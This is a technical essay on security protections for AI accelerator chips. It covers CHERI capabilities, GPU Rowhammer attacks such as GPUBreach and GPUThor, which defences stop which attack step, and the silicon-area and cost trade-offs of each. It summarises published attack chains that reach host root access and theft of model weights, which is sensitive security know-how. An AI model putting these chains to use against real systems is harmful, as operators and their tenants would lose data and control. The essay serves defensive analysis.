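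Ten flaws in 13,000 hours is an encouraging result, but it cannot be converted into a percentage reduction because DARPA gives no count for the same attackers working against unprotected processors. DARPA also combines the results for all the designs, so they cannot be used to rate any single design. The finding about interactions is more useful for accelerators. An NVIDIA GPU depends on several firmware engines and a large driver, so there are many places where two parts that are each correct can create a flaw together.

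Microsoft researchers Joly and Amar also attacked CHERI themselves, using the JavaScript engine of WebKit, a browser engine that other developers had already adapted to CHERI. In one case, uninitialised memory led the engine to confuse two types of object, and they could then read past the end of one. The reads passed CHERI's checks because the engine's memory allocator did not yet set bounds for each object. Developers had already fixed this in a test version.

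In the other case, they planted a use-after-free bug and used it to make the program run a command of their choice. They could not forge capabilities, but they could copy valid ones from elsewhere in the program and reuse them for other purposes. One serious temporal bug can therefore be enough to defeat spatial safety, the only kind of memory safety that the CHERI-SIMT team has tested on a GPU. Because the bug was planted, the test does not show how often such flaws occur.

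### What the Morello proof covers

Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, describes a computer-checked proof about the instruction set of Morello, Arm's CHERI prototype. It shows that software cannot obtain a capability it could not already reach until it passes control to another part of the system, for example by triggering an exception that switches to the operating system.

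Arm's instruction set specification is 62,000 lines long and became 210,000 lines when the team translated it for the proof software. The main proof took about 24 person-months. The team found three errors in the specification that would have broken the guarantee. Arm fixed them before manufacturing the chip, since nobody could have repaired them afterwards.

For that one property, the result is stronger evidence than any attack exercise could provide. But it applies only to the specification, so it does not show that Morello's circuits follow it, and it does not cover leaks through timing or power use. It also assumes that the mapping from virtual to physical addresses stays fixed, so whatever controls the page tables must be trustworthy. Rowhammer can break that assumption on a GPU.

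### Rowhammer on GPUs

Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of tiny cells. Accessing one row many times in quick succession can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip their bits. This attack, called Rowhammer, is a good test of features that check a program's accesses, because the attacking program touches only memory it is allowed to use.

Attackers have used Rowhammer on CPUs for more than a decade. In 2025, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated GPUHammer, the first successful Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. They flipped bits on an RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. A single flip in a model's weights reduced its accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%, although TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* puts the reduced accuracy at 1%.

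Three attacks that changed page tables instead of weights followed in early 2026, and a fourth in August. The table below gives the bit flips each caused on the A6000, according to the paper on *GPUThor*, the most recent attack. "Root" means full administrator rights.

| Attack | Bit flips per GB, error correction off | Most serious outcome | Error correction during that outcome | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
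| GPUHammer | 16 | A model gave wrong answers | Off | Not relevant |
| GeForge | 18 | Root on the host | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root on the host | Off | On |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Root on the host | Off | Off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root on the host | On | On |

Lin and colleagues, who developed GPUBreach, said in the spring that GDDRHammer did not gain root access, but the later GPUThor paper, which several of them co-wrote, says that it did.

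Besides taking over the host, GPUBreach let an ordinary program read other programs' data on the same GPU, including secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and the weights of a language model. In another test, Lin and colleagues altered one instruction of an NVIDIA mathematics library in GPU memory, which cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The models' speed changed by less than 7%, and a user could not easily have inspected the altered code.

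These results show that page tables don't keep programs apart if an attacker can change the tables, and that an IOMMU doesn't necessarily protect the host from a compromised GPU. In GPUBreach, the IOMMU worked correctly and the GPU wrote only to buffers it was supposed to share with the driver, but the driver used values from those buffers without checking them. GPUBreach reports dozens of places in NVIDIA's driver code with this problem, and the host attack worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

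### Why error correction was not enough

The four earlier attacks fail if the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) is on, because ECC repairs single flipped bits. Many owners leave it off because it takes up 6.25% of the memory on these cards and can slow them by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers whose workstation GPUs had ECC off by default.

The GPUThor attack flips so many bits that some flips land in the same small block of data. Across four cards with ECC off, GPUThor reports 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three. ECC can detect two flips in a block but not correct them. When there are three, it may change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error.

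With ECC on, the A6000 suffered an unrepairable error about once an hour. Each error stops every job on the card and requires a reset, which can take a cloud provider up to 20 minutes. An attacker can therefore keep a shared GPU out of service. Two attacks also gained root. One used a silent error and worked with the IOMMU on. The other exploited the few milliseconds between an unrepairable error and the GPU stopping, but it was demonstrated only with the IOMMU off.

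The paper demonstrates root access with ECC on only for the A6000, because the other three cards were hosted by a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reports this result for all four cards.

The risk depends heavily on the type of memory. All the flips occurred in GDDR6 memory on cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. GPUThor reports none on the cards it tested with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6. The Next Web adds GDDR7 to the list of memory types without flips. Most data-centre GPUs for AI use HBM, so nobody has yet shown this attack on the chips that train the largest models.

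That is reassuring but does not prove that HBM is immune. GDDR6 seemed far less vulnerable than CPU memory until GPUThor showed how to access it more intensively. The paper also notes that the A100, an Ampere data-centre GPU, has error correction of about the same strength, so an attacker who managed to cause a triple flip there could still gain control.

### How vendors responded

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers in July 2025 to turn on ECC. The GPUBreach team reported its findings to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and later to Google, Microsoft and AWS. NVIDIA replied that it might update its July notice. Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty, as BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* also reports. Google has paid $43,000 for some Chrome flaws, so it evidently did not treat this one as urgent. But the payment is weak evidence about the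 real danger, because Google made neither the memory nor the driver.

The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and kept it secret until late August at the company's request. NVIDIA published a new notice that month. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, and it recommends data-centre products for customers who need more assurance. It also tells operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. NVIDIA did not assign the flaw a number in the public vulnerability catalogue.

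Much of this is sensible, but NVIDIA is too optimistic about the IOMMU. According to OSG, NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. It does block the direct route into host memory that GDDRHammer and GeForge use, but GPUBreach and one version of GPUThor succeeded with the IOMMU on.

The researchers say a complete fix needs new memory hardware, such as chips that count how often a program accesses each row and refresh the neighbouring rows in time. Until then, they advise cloud providers not to share one GPU among customers who do not trust each other. Monitoring also helps, but silent errors do not trigger the repair mechanism that administrators would watch, and the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

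### Which features would have stopped which step

Capabilities in the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs) would not have prevented the bit flips. The attacking program reads its own buffers, within their bounds and with permission, so every access passes the capability check. Bounds tables and memory tags would allow these reads too. Secure boot does not help because the data changes after the chip has started.

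Capabilities would not have stopped an attacker with a corrupted page table either, since they apply only to virtual addresses. Better defences at this step protect the page tables. The driver could store them well away from users' data, so that a program could not place its own buffers in neighbouring rows. The hardware could also store a short keyed checksum with each table entry and reject any entry that does not match its checksum. Lin and colleagues expect such checksums to stop GPUBreach completely.

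The final step, from the GPU to the host, was different because it relied on an ordinary software bug. The driver accepted a message length from the GPU without checking it, copied more data than its buffer could hold and overwrote the neighbouring data. The attackers used this to change a value in the kernel and gain administrator access. A simple length check would have prevented the overflow, and so would a driver written in Rust if the copy used Rust's checked operations.

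CHERI on the host CPU might also have stopped the overflow, depending on how the driver allocates its memory. If the buffer and the neighbouring data are separate allocations, the copy would exceed the capability's bounds and raise an exception. If the driver divides one large block itself, the default bounds cover both, and CHERI would not detect the overflow. Catching the overflow would probably crash the driver, but a crash is far less harmful than an attacker gaining root access.

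Moving the driver out of the kernel, as in the Panfrost experiment, would also limit the damage. An attacker could still use the overflow to take control of the driver, and so of the GPU, but the driver could no longer write to the part of kernel memory that records who is an administrator.

| Attack and outcome | ECC | IOMMU | Capabilities in the SMs | Memory-safe driver | Driver outside the kernel |
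|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer: wrong answers from a model | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge: root through direct access to host memory | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| GPUBreach: theft of other programs' GPU data | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| GPUBreach: root through the driver | Stops it | Did not stop it | No effect | Should stop it | Should prevent root |
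| GPUThor: repeated resets | Did not stop it | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| GPUThor: root through a silent error | Did not stop it | Did not stop it | No effect | Should stop it | Should prevent root |
| GPUThor: root after a detected error | Did not stop it | Makes it much harder | No effect | No effect while the IOMMU is off | No effect while the IOMMU is off |

The entries for ECC and the IOMMU come mostly from experiments. The last three columns are inferred from how the features work, since nobody has run these attacks against a GPU with capabilities or against a rebuilt NVIDIA driver. The table omits Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) and confidential computing because Lin and colleagues list their effect on GPUBreach as unknown. Both are features of server GPUs, most of which use HBM, so testing them would first require causing bit flips in HBM.

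Based on the table, a sensible first step for a cloud provider with GDDR6 cards is to turn on ECC and the IOMMU, which stops all four earlier attacks but not GPUThor. The second is to give each customer a whole GPU, which removes the neighbours whose data an attacker could steal. The third is to fix the driver's length checks, which protects the host from a customer who has taken over the GPU.

### Faults aimed at CHERI itself

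Rowhammer is also a problem for CHERI, because an attacker who can flip bits in memory may flip some that belong to a capability. Schreyer investigated this in her master's thesis at Ericsson, using an emulated RISC-V processor with CHERI. She simulated flipped bits in a capability or its tag, and a fault that makes the processor skip a capability check.

One researcher demonstrated four kinds of attack that CHERI normally prevents: a buffer overflow, a use-after-free, a change to data that controls a program's decisions, and a diversion of the program to code of the attacker's choice. Each needed only one or two faults. For example, flipping the right bit in the bounds of a small buffer's capability can make it cover the memory next to the buffer, so the hardware allows an overflow that it would otherwise have blocked.

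These counts are the minimum number of faults an attacker would need, because the emulator could place each fault exactly. On a real chip, an attacker would have to find a weak memory cell in the right place or time a disturbance to a single instruction. CHERI's specification also excludes physical faults from the threats it covers. CHERI still made the attacks harder, because the same bugs can be exploited on an ordinary processor without any faults.

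The exclusion is harder to justify on a machine where software alone can cause faults. A GPU with CHERI would keep its tags in the same memory as everything else. Programs cannot address the region that holds the tags, but they may be able to address neighbouring rows. Schreyer proposes error correction for capabilities and their tags, checksums on their fields, and hardware that performs the most important checks twice. GPUThor defeated the standard form of error correction, so a GPU with CHERI and GDDR6 memory would need one of the stronger options, or memory chips that prevent bit flips.

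## What the protections cost in silicon area and margin

Researchers usually report the chip area a protection takes up as a percentage, which means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. For example, the CHERIoT circuits make a small control core 57% larger but the whole OpenTitan chip around it only about 1% larger.

### From a block to the whole die

If a protection makes a block grow by a fraction *a*, and that block fills a share *s* of the die, the whole die grows by:

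*g* = *a* × *s*

If several kinds of block grow, the designer multiplies each kind's growth by its share of the die and adds up the results. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI technology overview* (2025), a presentation from a group that promotes the technology, says that CHERI made one of Codasip's commercial processors 4% larger. If a control processor of that kind filled 0.1% of an accelerator's die, CHERI would enlarge the die by 0.004%.

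The overhead of CHERI in the SMs is harder to convert to area on a commercial die. The 17.8% increase in CHERI-SIMT applies to the logic of one simple SM on an FPGA. The comparable logic on a commercial die schedules warps, decodes instructions and does ordinary integer and floating-point arithmetic. It excludes the matrix units, caches, register files, memory controllers and links. NVIDIA does not publish how much of its dies this logic fills, so the table uses three assumed shares of an 800 mm² die.

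| Share of the die that is comparable logic (*s*) | Growth of the die (*g*) | Extra area |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 14 mm² |
| 25% | 4.5% | 36 mm² |
| 50% | 8.9% | 71 mm² |

Counting transistors gives a rough check on which row is most realistic. In the prototype, CHERI added about 1.25 times the logic of a 32-bit multiplier to each lane. A textbook multiplier of that size has about 34,000 transistors, from about 1,000 one-bit adders with 28 transistors each and 1,000 small gates with six each. CHERI would add about 42,000 per lane. NVIDIA says its Blackwell Ultra GPU has 160 SMs with 128 ordinary arithmetic units each. Counting each unit as one lane, the total would be about 870 million transistors, or 0.4% of the chip's 208 billion.

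This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. FPGA modules do not convert exactly into transistor counts, 64-bit addresses need wider circuits than the prototype's 32-bit ones, and transistors in logic take up more room than those in memory. Even so, the first row of the table looks much more plausible than the third.

CHERI also increased the prototype's on-chip memory by 238 kilobits, or about 30 KB per SM. Naylor and colleagues describe a typical commercial SM as having 256 KB of registers, 64 KB of scratchpad, 64 KB of first-level cache and a 128–256 KB share of the L2 cache. Blackwell Ultra has another 256 KB per SM for its matrix units. An extra 30 KB would be 3–4% of the combined total. If memory fills 30% of the die, this adds about one percentage point to *g*.

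Together, the logic and memory would enlarge the die by perhaps 1.5% to 3%. The examples below use 2%.

### Area, yield and the cost of a good die

A larger die costs more for two reasons. Fewer dies fit on each silicon wafer, and each die is more likely to contain a manufacturing defect. If a process leaves an average of *D* fatal defects per square centimetre and they fall at random, a die of area *A* has an average of *D* × *A* defects. The share of dies with none, called the yield, is:

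yield = exp(−*D* × *A*)

The cost of a good die is the cost of its silicon divided by the yield. With *C* as the price of a square centimetre of processed wafer:

cost per good die = *C* × *A* × exp(*D* × *A*)

If the die grows by *g*, its cost is multiplied by:

(1 + *g*) × exp(*D* × *A* × *g*)

On an 8 cm² die with 0.1 defects per cm², a 2% increase in area lowers the yield from 44.9% to 44.2% and raises the cost of the die by 3.6%, because 1.02 × exp(0.1 × 8 × 0.02) is about 1.036. For small increases, the cost rises by about *g* × (1 + *D* × *A*), which is 1.8*g* here. The same 2% would raise the cost of a 1 cm² die by only 2.2%. At the three values of *g* in the table above, the cost of an 8 cm² die would rise by 3.2%, 8.2% and 16.9%.

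The defect rate in this example is a public figure from 2020, when Cutress's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* reported 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm² for the 5-nanometre process of TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's data-centre chips. Defect rates fall as a factory gains experience with a process, as the chart described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (April 2025) also shows, so a designer should use the foundry's current number.

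Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* provides figures to test the formula on a real product. It assumes a $17,000 wafer, two dies of about 800 mm² per GPU, and a yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. Across that range, a 2% larger die would cost 2.7% to 3.9% more, so the result does not depend much on the exact defect rate.

The formula is pessimistic in one respect, since it assumes that every defect ruins the die. GPU makers can disable a faulty SM and sell the rest of the chip, so defects in security logic inside an SM would ruin fewer dies than the formula predicts. The true increase would be closer to 2%.

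### When the die cannot grow

The calculation so far assumes that the designer can enlarge the die. The biggest accelerators' dies can't grow because they are already at the reticle limit, the largest area that chipmaking equipment can expose as one die. NVIDIA describes the two compute dies of its Rubin GPU as reticle-limited, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each at around 800 mm². On such a die, new security logic has to displace something else, most obviously compute.

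Suppose a die costs $300 and the finished accelerator sells for $30,000. If the die could grow by 2% to fit the security logic, the extra silicon would cost about $11. If the logic instead reduces throughput by 2%, and customers pay in proportion to throughput, the vendor loses $600 per chip, about 55 times the cost of the extra silicon.

Published estimates for real chips lead to the same conclusion:

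| | Illustration | NVIDIA B200 | NVIDIA Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies, per GPU | $300 | $900 | No estimate |
| Cost of 2% more die area | $11 | $25–35 | No estimate |
| Selling price | $30,000 | $30,000–40,000 | $55,000 |
| 2% of the selling price | $600 | $600–800 | $1,100 |

The B200 costs and prices come from Epoch AI. The Rubin price is a Morgan Stanley estimate for large cloud companies, reported in the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*.

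The gap is so wide because the compute dies account for less than 15% of what a B200 costs to make. The HBM costs $2,900 and the packaging $1,100. Packages that fail their tests add about $1,000, since nobody can recover the dies and memory inside them. The vendor pays for all of this even if the dies contain 2% less arithmetic. Packaging failures also raise the cost of any extra silicon, but even in Epoch AI's worst case, where 35% of packages fail, 2% more die area would cost no more than about $54 per working GPU.

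In terms of margin, a $30,000 B200 that costs $6,400 to make leaves $23,600, or 78.7% of the price. Spending another $35 on silicon would lower the margin by about a tenth of a percentage point. Cutting the price by $600 would lower it by about half a point, to 78.2%. The percentage barely moves, but the vendor loses 2.5% of its gross profit on every chip. (Epoch AI's cost estimate leaves out research and development, so the vendor's real profit is smaller.)

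A buyer could lose more than the price of the GPU alone suggests. Morgan Stanley puts a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at about $7.8 million, including CPUs, memory, networking and cooling. If the rack does 2% less work, the buyer loses about $156,000 of its value, or almost $2,200 per GPU.

### How much throughput 2% of the die is worth

The $600 figure assumes that losing 2% of the die reduces throughput by 2%, so it could be too low or too high. It could be too low because SMs fill only part of the die. If they fill half, taking the 2% entirely from SMs removes 4% of them, or about nine of Rubin's 224.

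On the other hand, losing a few SMs would hardly slow some jobs. According to NVIDIA, token-by-token text generation depends more on the memory system than on peak compute. The loss should therefore matter less there than in training, where arithmetic is more often the bottleneck. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) also reports that several large cloud companies and AI labs run their GPUs below full power. A chip limited by power rather than by its number of SMs could lose a few and run the rest slightly faster.

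A designer could also make room for security logic by removing a feature that customers rarely use. AMD's MI355X, for example, dropped support for skipping zeros in some low-precision formats. Chu and colleagues say AMD did this to save silicon area, and that programmers had mostly ignored the feature. Replacing such a feature with security logic would lose almost no sales, but removing it frees the space only once, and other teams will want that space too.

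Designers can also get around the limit by moving circuits to a separate die. Rubin has its external links on small chiplets beside the two main dies. A designer could put link encryption or a root of trust there, where an extra square millimetre costs little more than its silicon and packaging. Capability checks are harder to move because they have to run inside the SM on every memory access.

### The spare SMs on today's chips

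NVIDIA already sells a GPU with 7.5% of its SMs switched off, so giving up another 2% for security may seem trivial. In *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, Chen and Patel (2026) tested a B200 and found 39 working pairs of SMs on one die and 35 on the other, for a total of 148 SMs out of the 160 in the full design.

The disabled SMs do not leave usable space, however. Defects can land anywhere, and Chen and Patel found that the number of disabled SMs varies between parts of the same chip and between its two dies. The designer has to place the security logic before manufacturing, when nobody knows which SMs will fail. To make room for it, the designer would have to include fewer SMs.

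Suppose NVIDIA had designed the B200 with 156 SMs and used the freed space for security. Every good chip would still have 148 working SMs, but the design would have eight spares instead of 12. A chip with eight or fewer faulty SMs would sell as before, but one with nine to 12 would no longer qualify. The average loss per chip would be:

share of chips with 9–12 faulty SMs × value lost on each of those chips

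If 2% of chips were in that range and each lost $10,000 by selling as a lesser model, the average loss would be $200.

The real share could be much smaller. If SMs fill half of the B200's 16 cm² of silicon, a rate of 0.1 defects per cm² would leave an average of 0.8 faulty SMs per GPU, and random defects would almost never disable nine. NVIDIA probably has other reasons for including so many spares. Some SMs may run too slowly or draw too much power, defects tend to cluster, and software needs every B200 to offer about the same resources. Only NVIDIA has the test results needed to determine the real share.

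The objection is therefore partly right. On a chip with many spares, the first 2% might cost far less than $600. The objection is weaker for a chip with few spares. NVIDIA's Vera CPU has 91 cores and uses 88, so giving up 2% of the cores would remove two of the three spares.

Working SMs are also worth money. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* compares two NVIDIA cards that use the same 750 mm² die, which has 192 SMs. The workstation card has 188 enabled and the gaming card has 170. NVIDIA can sell its best dies in the workstation card. The cards also differ in memory, so their price gap does not show what an SM is worth. If a chip's spare SMs work and customers would pay for them, using their space for security costs the vendor that income.

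### Small blocks and off-switches

Circuits that a chip needs only once barely affect these calculations. CHERIoT adds about 33,000 gates to a control core. At four transistors per gate, this is 132,000 transistors, or 0.00004% of the 336 billion in a Rubin GPU. Adding CHERIoT to ten such cores would raise the share to 0.0004%.

Even a block that repeats thousands of times can be cheap if it is small enough. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of tiny "security blocks" in each accelerator so that a stolen or smuggled chip stops working. Each block works on its own:

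1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if it is valid, increases the allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it runs out, the block stops the piece of essential logic it controls, such as a switch that directs data across the chip.

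A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Most of each block is a signature checker of about 9,000 gates. Petrie estimates that a whole block needs under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need fewer than 400 million.

| GPU | Transistors | Share taken by 10,000 off-switch blocks |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 billion | 0.5% |
| Blackwell | 208 billion | 0.19% |
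| Rubin | 336 billion | 0.12% |

Petrie treats the 0.5% of transistors as 0.5% of the area. This is probably a little optimistic because memory packs transistors more tightly than logic, and each block needs wiring to carry random numbers out and licences in. Even at twice the predicted area, the blocks would fill only about 0.25% of Rubin.

The proposal has harder problems than area. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout and that a flaw in them could stop honest customers from using their chips. A manufacturing defect in one block could disable the logic it controls, so the vendor would need spare blocks or a bypass that a thief could not use. The design has not been built, and nobody has measured its effect on clock speed or yield.

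### Costs outside the die area

Epoch AI assumes that HBM costs about $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the 2.25 GB of CHERI tags on a 288 GB GPU would cost $34, about as much as the extra silicon. The 36 GB that cuCatch needs for its records would cost $540. HBM can therefore cost much more than logic for a protection that stores data about every block of memory. Rubin uses a newer kind of HBM, which may cost more.

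Rubin has up to 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so a protection scheme that uses 1% of it takes up 220 GB/s. Vendors' claims about bandwidth need checking. Asad and Grunseid measured 11–18% less bandwidth on Blackwell's encrypted NVLink than on the unencrypted link, although NVIDIA says the two have "near-identical throughput".

A Rubin GPU can draw up to 2,300 W. If security logic used 2% of that, it would take 46 W per GPU, or 3.3 kW for a rack of 72. This would reduce speed by less than 2% at the highest power setting, which Chu and colleagues report raises a rack's power by 20% over the efficient setting but improves performance by much less. Naylor and colleagues did not publish power measurements for CHERI-SIMT, which is a serious gap for chips that often reach their power limit before they run out of SMs.

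Adding CHERI did not slow CHERI-SIMT's 180 MHz clock, but Rubin runs at about 2.4 GHz, 13 times as fast, so a check that fits easily into a CHERI-SIMT cycle may not fit into one of Rubin's. A designer can add another pipeline stage or, as Petrie suggests for off-switches, move the check to a part of the circuit with more timing slack. If neither works, the whole chip has to slow down, and a 1% slower clock loses about as much compute as removing 1% of the SMs.

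**Design and verification.** In *Managing Security Trade-offs Against Economics of Chip Design* (2022), Microsoft's Serge Leef put the cost of designing even a simple system-on-chip at more than $30 million, with a design cycle of nine to 12 months. The cost per chip depends on sales volume. Epoch AI assumes that NVIDIA will ship 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell GPUs, so $30 million of extra design work would add about $6 to each. For a start-up that sells 10,000 accelerators, the same work would add $3,000 per chip. Small vendors therefore have a strong reason to use an open design that others have already tested, such as Caliptra or OpenTitan.

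Some physical defences also make the rest of the chip worse. Leef describes software that would rearrange a chip's layout to block probes, with the goal of shielding 90% of the sensitive structures while making performance, power and area no more than 10% worse. A 10% loss would be far too much for a whole accelerator, but could be acceptable for the small block that stores its keys. Leef also lists measuring security among the main unsolved problems in this kind of optimisation. Security has no agreed unit, so designers can't weigh it against area or power as confidently as they can weigh those two against each other.

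A vendor may worry more about a security feature that risks delaying the chip than about one that takes up 2% of the die. If NVIDIA sold 4.8 million GPUs evenly over two years, it would sell 200,000 a month. A one-month delay would then postpone about $4.7 billion in gross profit, at $23,600 per GPU, while losing $600 on every GPU would cost $2.9 billion in total. Most of the postponed profit would still arrive later, unless customers bought from a competitor or the next generation made the chip obsolete.

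In Semiconductor Engineering's industry panel *Why Data Is So Difficult To Protect In AI Chips*, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys listed software development and upkeep among the costs of security, along with chip area and the price of buying a design. The CHERI Alliance says that developers have to adapt less than 0.5% of application code. In a three-million-line driver, 0.5% would be 15,000 lines. The real number could be higher because drivers handle addresses more directly than applications do, and the Alliance says that operating systems and low-level drivers need additional work.

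### Two chips with a 1% budget

Imagine a GPU with two 800 mm² dies and 224 SMs that fill half of the silicon. A 1% budget for security allows 16 mm². Vendors publish few of the necessary figures, so the allowances below are planning estimates, mostly rounded up:

- **Root of trust:** 2 mm² for the boot and attestation engines, or 0.13%.
- **CHERIoT in ten control cores:** 0.02%, even at the size measured in an old 45-nanometre process.
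- **Link encryption:** 0.1%. An encryption pipeline that handles 16 bytes per cycle at 2 GHz processes 32 GB/s, so Rubin's 3,600 GB/s of NVLink traffic needs about 113. If each has 300,000 gates, they add up to 0.04% of the chip's transistors. The rest of the allowance covers PCIe, buffers and key storage.
- **Memory checks in the SMs:** 0.2% for a scheme such as GPUArmor. Its full area is unpublished, so this allowance comes from GPUShield, which would need 19 mm² for 224 SMs at 45 nanometres. Even a tenfold shrink, which is cautious for a modern process, would reduce that to 0.12% of the chip.
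- **Stronger separation between tenants:** 0.15% for migration counters and address-translation caches that partitions do not share, and for checksums on page table entries.

| Feature | Shared cloud GPU | Single-tenant training chip |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| CHERIoT in control cores | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Link encryption | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Memory checks in the SMs | 0.20% | – |
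| Separation between tenants | 0.15% | – |
| **Total** | **0.60%** | **0.25%** |
| **Left for compute** | **0.40%** | **0.75%** |

The shared cloud GPU needs almost every protection on the list, because its customers do not trust each other or the operator, and some run services that process files from strangers. CHERI in the SMs would protect those services better against persistent attackers, but it does not fit in the 1% area budget. It adds 17.8% to comparable logic, which alone would use up the budget unless that logic filled less than 5.6% of the die. CHERI would probably take about 2% of the die. If all of that area came from the SMs, the GPU could lose up to 4% of its compute, worth $2,200 on a $55,000 GPU. That might be reasonable for a product aimed at banks or hospitals, but it is hard to justify on every GPU in a general-purpose cloud.

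The training chip runs only one company's code, in that company's own building. It has no other tenants to isolate, and its kernels seldom process hostile files directly, so the designer can leave out the hardware checks and use testing tools to find memory bugs. The root of trust and the protected control cores are still worth including because altered firmware could expose the company's most valuable weights. Link encryption takes 0.1% of the area and is worth including as an option. The company can leave it off in its own building, where it would slow training considerably, and turn it on if it later rents space in another company's data centre. If theft or smuggling is a concern, 10,000 off-switch blocks would add another 0.12%.

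Without off-switches, the training chip would have 0.75% of its area free, enough for three more streaming multiprocessors. These would increase its compute by 1.3%, which is worth up to about $740 at Rubin's price.

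## Why chip vendors adopt the protections slowly

Vendors have adopted some of these protections quickly and others hardly at all. Signed boot is routine, and NVIDIA has required signatures on some of its GPU firmware since 2014. Confidential computing arrived later and spread within a few chip generations. Intel and AMD offered it in server CPUs by 2017. NVIDIA announced it for the H100 in 2022 and extended it to linked GPUs with Blackwell, and Google announced its first confidential TPU in November 2026. CHERI dates from 2010, but only research prototypes such as CHERI-SIMT use it on accelerator compute cores so far.

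Announcements from autumn 2026 do not change that. Hackett (2026), in *SCI Semiconductor*, describes microcontrollers and processors with CHERI that the British company SCI is developing. Codasip now concentrates entirely on CHERI, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Onsemi picks up Codasip’s low-end RISC-V business for $14.5 million* (2026), but its products are CPUs. Coverage of Google's two new TPU systems does not mention CHERI-style capabilities. The nearest exception is Google's Coral NPU, which Google said in October 2025 it was designing to support CHERI. That support was only planned, and the NPU is a tiny open design for small battery-powered devices, not a data-centre GPU.

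The three protections differ in who gains from them and in how many companies have to change something:

| Protection | Who gains most directly | Who has to change something |
|---|---|---|
| Signed boot | The vendor and its customers | The vendor |
| Confidential computing | Customers who put data or models on someone else's machine | The vendor, the CPU maker and the cloud provider; most model code runs as before |
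| Capabilities in the compute cores | People whose data a service handles | The vendor, compiler and library developers, customers, and probably the maker of the host CPU |

Signed boot protects the vendor's own revenue by stopping buyers from loading their own firmware. Without it, NVIDIA could not sell the same silicon as both a cheap mining card and an expensive data-centre GPU. A vendor would want signature checks for this reason even if no customer asked for them.

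### The vendors' case

Buyers compare accelerators by speed and price, and on the largest dies security logic takes space that could hold compute. Mike Borza of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that protecting an AI chip's memory also adds latency. Each delay is only a few clock cycles, but the delays add up over a great many memory accesses. In the same interviews, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus described shuffling and masking a model's calculations to keep power measurements from revealing the model, which takes time and power and reduces performance.

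Engineers leave out the part of a protection that adds more overhead. Borza said that security experts generally consider encryption without integrity protection risky, but that people use it anyway because integrity protection adds too much overhead. Intel and AMD made a similar choice when they left out protection against replayed memory.

Security is also hard to measure. A designer can change a setting and show that the chip is 10% smaller, but has no comparable number for a gain in security, as Nicole Fern of the test-equipment company Keysight pointed out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Tradeoffs*. Borza added that a successful defence sends attackers elsewhere, so nobody knows what the attack would have cost. Mark Tehranipoor, a University of Florida professor who also co-founded a security company, thinks the problem has no solution because engineers know how physical defects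 behave but cannot list every idea an attacker might have.

Tehranipoor is right about a single score for a whole chip, but the benefits of some protections are easy to state. Confidential computing sells better than memory safety, perhaps partly because vendors can tell a bank's auditor that the cloud operator cannot read the bank's data. The auditor will ask about that, but not about whether memory safety would have stopped 38% of past driver flaws.

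Timing is another obstacle. A vendor fixes the contents of a streaming multiprocessor years before customers can buy it, so designers must guess which attacks will matter by then. Even the choice of an existing part can depend on the schedule. TechRadar cites a report that Google chose the TPU 8tx's host CPU partly to fit its 2027 qualification schedule. The CPU belongs to a family that AMD launched in October 2024.

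Vendors also have to keep existing CUDA code working, including closed libraries that customers cannot recompile. This is a strong objection to CHERI but a weaker one to memory tags or GPUArmor.

Most large buyers run code they trust on machines they control, so they gain little from protection against hostile tenants or operators. A vendor that designs for its biggest customers will therefore put other features first.

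This last argument is convincing for isolation between tenants but less so for memory safety, because trusted programmers write buffer overflows too. Haydn Povey, SCI's chief executive, said in Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026) that AI is finding hundreds of critical vulnerabilities and writing a lot of code of unknown quality. He sells memory-safe chips, so he has reason to stress the danger. AI tools can also help developers find bugs before release, which would reduce the need for his product.

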